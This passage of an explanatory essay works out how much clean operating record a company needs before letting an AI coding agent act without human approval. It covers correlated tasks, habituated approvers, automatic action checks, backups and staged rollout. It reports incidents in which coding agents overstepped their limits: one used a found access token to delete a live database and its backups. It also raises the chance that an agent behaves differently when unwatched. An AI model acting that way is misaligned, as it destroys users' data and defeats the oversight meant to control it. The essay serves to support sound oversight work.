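The tasks also come in projects of about 100 each, and the agent tends to do either well or badly throughout a project. With a correlation of 0.05 between tasks in the same project, the design effect is 5.95. That raises the requirement to about 223,000 tasks, or 112 days.

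Evidence from outside the operating record can shorten the wait. Suppose engineers have built and verified a separate program that limits which commands the agent can run, and the assessor can therefore justify 90% confidence that the agent loses data in no more than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a tenth of the target rate. The conservative method of Zhao and colleagues then cuts the requirement to about 62,000 tasks, or 31 days. The 90% confidence must come from evidence other than the approved tasks that the company is about to count.

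Multiplying the corrections is only approximate, because they interact. Suppose the agent loses data in one project in 500, and in 5% of the tasks within that project, for an average of 1 in 10,000 tasks. An affected project would have about five losses. Even with 80% detection, somebody would notice at least one of them 98% of the time, so missed failures barely affect the estimate. A direct calculation gives 152,000 tasks instead of 223,000, or 42,000 instead of 62,000 with the prior. Multiplying can also give too low a figure if nobody ever recognises a certain kind of loss.

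The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Clean tasks | Days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62,000 | 31 |
| People notice every loss | 49,000 | 25 |
| People notice half | 99,000 | 49 |
| People notice 13.6% | 363,000 | 182 |
| Tasks are independent | 10,000 | 5 |
| Correlation is 0.2 | 216,000 | 108 |
| Prior confidence is 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Prior confidence is 70% | 173,000 | 87 |
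| Assessor uses no prior | 223,000 | 112 |
| Assessor uses no prior, and one loss occurs | 353,000 (including the loss) | 176 |
| Final confidence is 99% | 198,000 | 99 |
| Target is 1 in 100,000 | 617,000 | 309 |

The company can measure two of these inputs, the detection rate and the correlation. It can estimate the correlation by checking how much errors that are easy to reverse cluster within projects. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that developers report a related figure, the intraclass correlation, alongside an agent's accuracy.

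The correlation can be far above 0.05 when the work is nearly identical. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when language models judged each item ten times, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the company's 31 days would become 262.

### What approved actions can prove

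The company can collect this record while employees are still approving every change. For each change, the log should show the agent's original proposal, the employee's decision, and the outcome. If the employee approved the proposal unedited, the agent would probably have made the same change alone, so the outcome counts toward the record. If the employee refused or edited it, somebody has to work out what the original proposal would have done. A log of only the final changes would omit refused proposals and the original versions of edited ones.

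Refused actions can also help test an automatic check that reads each action an agent proposes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic tested such a check on 52 real cases in which its coding agent had overstepped, collected from actions that employees refused or that somebody flagged later. The check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The set also leaves out any failure that nobody noticed.

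Approvals are much weaker evidence if people grant them without reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a test of 1,053 paid professional testers, a research vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

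Employees protecting their own customers may do better than paid testers. But in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

The share of harmful changes that employees stop also determines how many more will reach live systems once approval ends. If employees stop 80%, five times as many will get through after that. If they stop 13.6%, the increase is only about 16%. Dropping approval then removes little protection, because customers were already exposed to nearly the full failure rate.

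A falling refusal rate is hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes in public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, while approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell during that period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality directly, and the agents may have improved.

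The company can distinguish between the two explanations with an audit. Auditors would grade about 300 early proposals and 300 late ones without seeing the dates or the original decisions. If the share of faulty proposals had really halved from 11.2% to 5.6%, samples of this size would give the auditors an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

A continuing audit should cover every proposal that deletes or overwrites data, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 daily changes are destructive. At five minutes each, an auditor could check all 20 and a random 20 of the others in under three and a half hours. After 31 days, the auditor would have read 620 of the supposedly harmless changes. If none caused a loss, the ceiling on their loss rate would be about 1 in 200. That is far from the target, but the sample would probably reveal a common kind of failure that nobody had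 thought to look for.

To measure how many dangerous changes employees catch, the company can plant harmless imitations, as Anthropic's vendor did. If employees refuse 40 of 50 imitations, the best estimate is 80%, but the assessor can only be 95% confident that they catch at least 68%. Using 68% raises the requirement from 62,000 tasks to about 72,000.

An automatic check may do better than the employees. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were meant to be obvious, so the company in this example would need to test the check on commands typical of its own work. Running the same check several times would add little if its judgments are as strongly correlated as those of the models above.

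### Limiting the damage instead of waiting

For irreversible harm, the company would need about four years to accumulate the 3 million clean tasks. With 80% detection and the same design effect, it would need about 30 years, and it would replace the underlying model many times before then. The company can reach the target much sooner by making its agent's mistakes less harmful.

For deletions, the calculation is

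rate of permanent loss = rate of wrongful deletion × chance that nobody can restore the data

The 31-day record supports a figure of 1 in 10,000 for the first factor. If the second factor is at most 1 in 100, their product is at most 1 in a million, which is the target.

Restoration can fail because people notice the deletion too late. A common safeguard is *delayed deletion*, which hides the data at first and erases it only after a set time. Suppose people take five days on average to notice a wrongful deletion, with the same chance of noticing each day. A two-day delay would then be too short for 67% of wrongful deletions. A seven-day delay, the default according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, would be too short for 25%, and a 30-day delay for 0.25%. Google Cloud allows up to 90 days.

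Restoration can also fail because the backup does not work. If 400 practice restorations all succeed, the rule of three puts a ceiling of 0.75% on the rate of such failures. Adding the 0.25% brings the total to 1%. An automated script could finish the practice runs in a month at 13 a day, about as long as the company needs to build its record on recoverable losses. The runs should cover databases of different sizes and kinds, because 400 restorations of one small database would prove little about the others.

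This multiplication is valid only if the agent's mistake cannot also disable the safeguard. In April 2026, a coding agent found an access token on a developer's computer and used it to delete a live database hosted by the cloud company Railway. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the company's dashboard. The programming interface that the agent used had no such delay, and the same command made the backups look unavailable.

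OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which appears to describe the same incident, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has since recovered all its data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the company had extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

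When another agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an education site, the developer using it responded in a similar way. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the remedies included extra backups, daily restoration tests and protection against deletion, none of which changed the agent.

Backups cannot undo all harm. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In those, 17% of the harmful operations were leaks of secrets such as passwords, which nobody can undo. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, it was impossible in 40% of cases. People may be more likely to report serious losses, so the share among all agent mistakes could be lower.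 To limit leaks, the company has to restrict what the agent can read and give it credentials that expire quickly and open only the system it is working on.

For purchases, the company can set a spending cap that the agent cannot change. The cap has to apply to all copies together, because if 40 copies can each spend $500 a day and a mistake goes unnoticed for five days, the loss could reach $100,000.

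Some safeguards also reduce the number of approvals. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the system held the changes for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less.

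A few actions should still need human approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends it for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. It also says that people, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the company in this example, the actions needing approval might include bulk deletions, changes to backups and changes to the agent's own permissions. Employees will have time to read the requests if there are 20 a day instead of 2,000.

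### The same estimate at 10 million tasks a day

Now suppose a provider runs the same agent for thousands of companies, with 10 million tasks a day in total. It can collect a clean record almost immediately, but the same failure rate causes far more harm.

| | Company, 2,000 tasks a day | Provider, 10 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete 30,000 tasks | 15 days | 4 minutes |
| Time to complete 3 million tasks | About 4 years | 7 hours |
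| Grave failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 | One every 500 days | Ten a day |
| Clean record needed to expect less than one grave failure in the next year | 3 years | 3 years |

A target of 1 in 1,000,000 might be acceptable to the company, but for the provider it means about 3,650 grave failures a year. Cutting that to one a year requires a rate of 1 in 3.65 billion. Showing a ceiling that low takes three years without a grave failure, however many tasks the agent performs each day, as with a fleet of cars. If the provider replaces the model every two months and counts each version separately, two months without a grave failure still leave a ceiling of 18 grave failures for the following year.

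Human approval is not a realistic alternative at this scale. At a minute per task, it would take almost 21,000 people working eight hours a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review their actions. Reviewers start approving by reflex, and they can do so for a long time before a failure gets through.

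The provider therefore depends even more on limiting damage. If its agents wrongly delete data in 1 in 10,000 tasks, they do so 1,000 times a day. A safeguard that fails to restore the data 1% of the time still leaves ten permanent losses a day. To expect only one a year, the provider needs a safeguard that fails at most once in 365,000 restorations. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 1.1 million practice restorations without a failure. At 1,000 a day these would take three years, but computers can run them in parallel. However, a single fault in the backup system could make thousands of restorations fail at once, so the provider also needs a second system that doesn't share the fault.

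Agents can also fail together. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) calculated design effects for groups of eight interacting copies of an agent. By its formula, eight copies whose results agree completely count as only one independent copy.

Releasing each update to a small share of customers first limits this kind of harm. If an update made grave failures 100 times as common, it would cause ten a day with 1% of the traffic while engineers looked for the fault, compared with 1,000 a day if every customer had it.

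### A staged plan for the company

The smaller company can now plan its expansion of the agent's permissions. Before the first stage, it writes down its definitions of failure, starts the practice restorations, sets the 30-day deletion delay and the spending cap, and chooses which actions will always need approval.

| Stage | Projects in which the agent works without routine approval | Length | Unapproved tasks | Data losses expected at the target rate |
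|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 days, or longer if the measured inputs require it | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10%, chosen at random | 30 days | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 50%, chosen at random | 30 days | 30,000 | 3 |
| 4 | All | Ongoing | 60,000 a month | 6 a month |

The random choice stops employees from picking only the easy projects. It also lets the company compare mild errors with and without approval, in case the agent behaves differently when nobody is checking each action. The second and third stages last 30 days so that people have time to notice most losses from one stage before the next begins. The plan reaches the final stage after about three months.

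The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends phased deployment of this kind, with automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. The company needs specific triggers:

- **Irreversible serious harm:** one case suspends all unapproved changes that day. The failure stays in the count after engineers fix its cause.
- **Recoverable data loss:** two cases within 18,000 unapproved tasks bring back full approval. If losses are independent and people notice them all, an agent that loses data once in 10,000 tasks will set off this trigger after about 22,000 tasks on average. One that is ten times better will set it off after about 707,000 on average.
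- **Easily reversed errors:** more than 30 in 2,000 tasks prompt an investigation. An agent exactly at the target rate would exceed that in about one batch in 75, if its errors were independent.
- **A failed restoration or a disabled backup:** the company requires approval for all deletions until the safeguard works again, because the estimate for permanent loss depends on it.
- **A new model, new tools or a new kind of customer:** the affected work goes back to the second stage, or to the first if the old evidence no longer applies.

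Two losses in the same project count as two for the second trigger, even though they are not independent, because they suggest a fault that will keep causing damage.

The company must also still be able to return to full approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills and attention that oversight requires. The company should keep enough trained reviewers to cover the 33 hours of review a day, or plan to run fewer tasks while full approval is back in force.

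### Judging someone else's claim

Suppose a vendor advertises that its agent has completed a million tasks without a serious incident. If the tasks were independent, the rule of three gives a ceiling of about 1 in 330,000 on the rate of serious incidents. The same claim would give a ceiling of about 1 in 1,300 if the tasks came from only 200 customers, with 5,000 tasks each and a correlation of 0.05 between tasks from the same customer.

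Assessors had told Ladkin and Littlewood that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating history and get a reliability level. Ladkin and Littlewood want a safety case to document both the history and that the conditions for the calculation hold. A buyer or regulator can use the following questions to ask for this evidence.

1. **What counts as a failure?** Ask when the vendor wrote the definition and whether it includes incidents that staff later repaired.
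2. **How much exposure is there, and in what unit?** A rate per action or per response can hide a much higher rate per task.
3. **How many separate customers, projects or sites does the record cover?** A million tasks from a few of them may be worth only a few thousand.
4. **Who looked for failures, and how many planted ones did they find?** Without a measured detection rate, a clean record may mean only that nobody checked.
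5. **What did people refuse, edit or reverse?** If they will not be there in future, count what they prevented.
6. **Which version produced the record?** Find out whether the model, tools or instructions have changed, and whether the agent starts each task from the same state.
7. **Does the record include the work that you will give it?** Look first for the riskiest tasks, such as those involving unfamiliar systems or files with no backup.
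8. **Is the claimed rate lower than three divided by the number of tasks?** If so, a clean record alone cannot support it at 95% confidence, and the vendor has to show what other evidence does.
9. **What supports any prior confidence?** Check that the vendor has not counted the same tasks twice, and repeat the calculation with a weaker prior.
10. **Which safeguards kept mistakes from becoming grave?** Ask for test results, and check that you will have the same safeguards and that the agent cannot switch them off.
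11. **How many failures would the claimed rate mean at your scale?** Multiply it by the number of tasks you expect in a year.
12. **What result would make the vendor withdraw the agent?** Get the answer in writing before the first failure.
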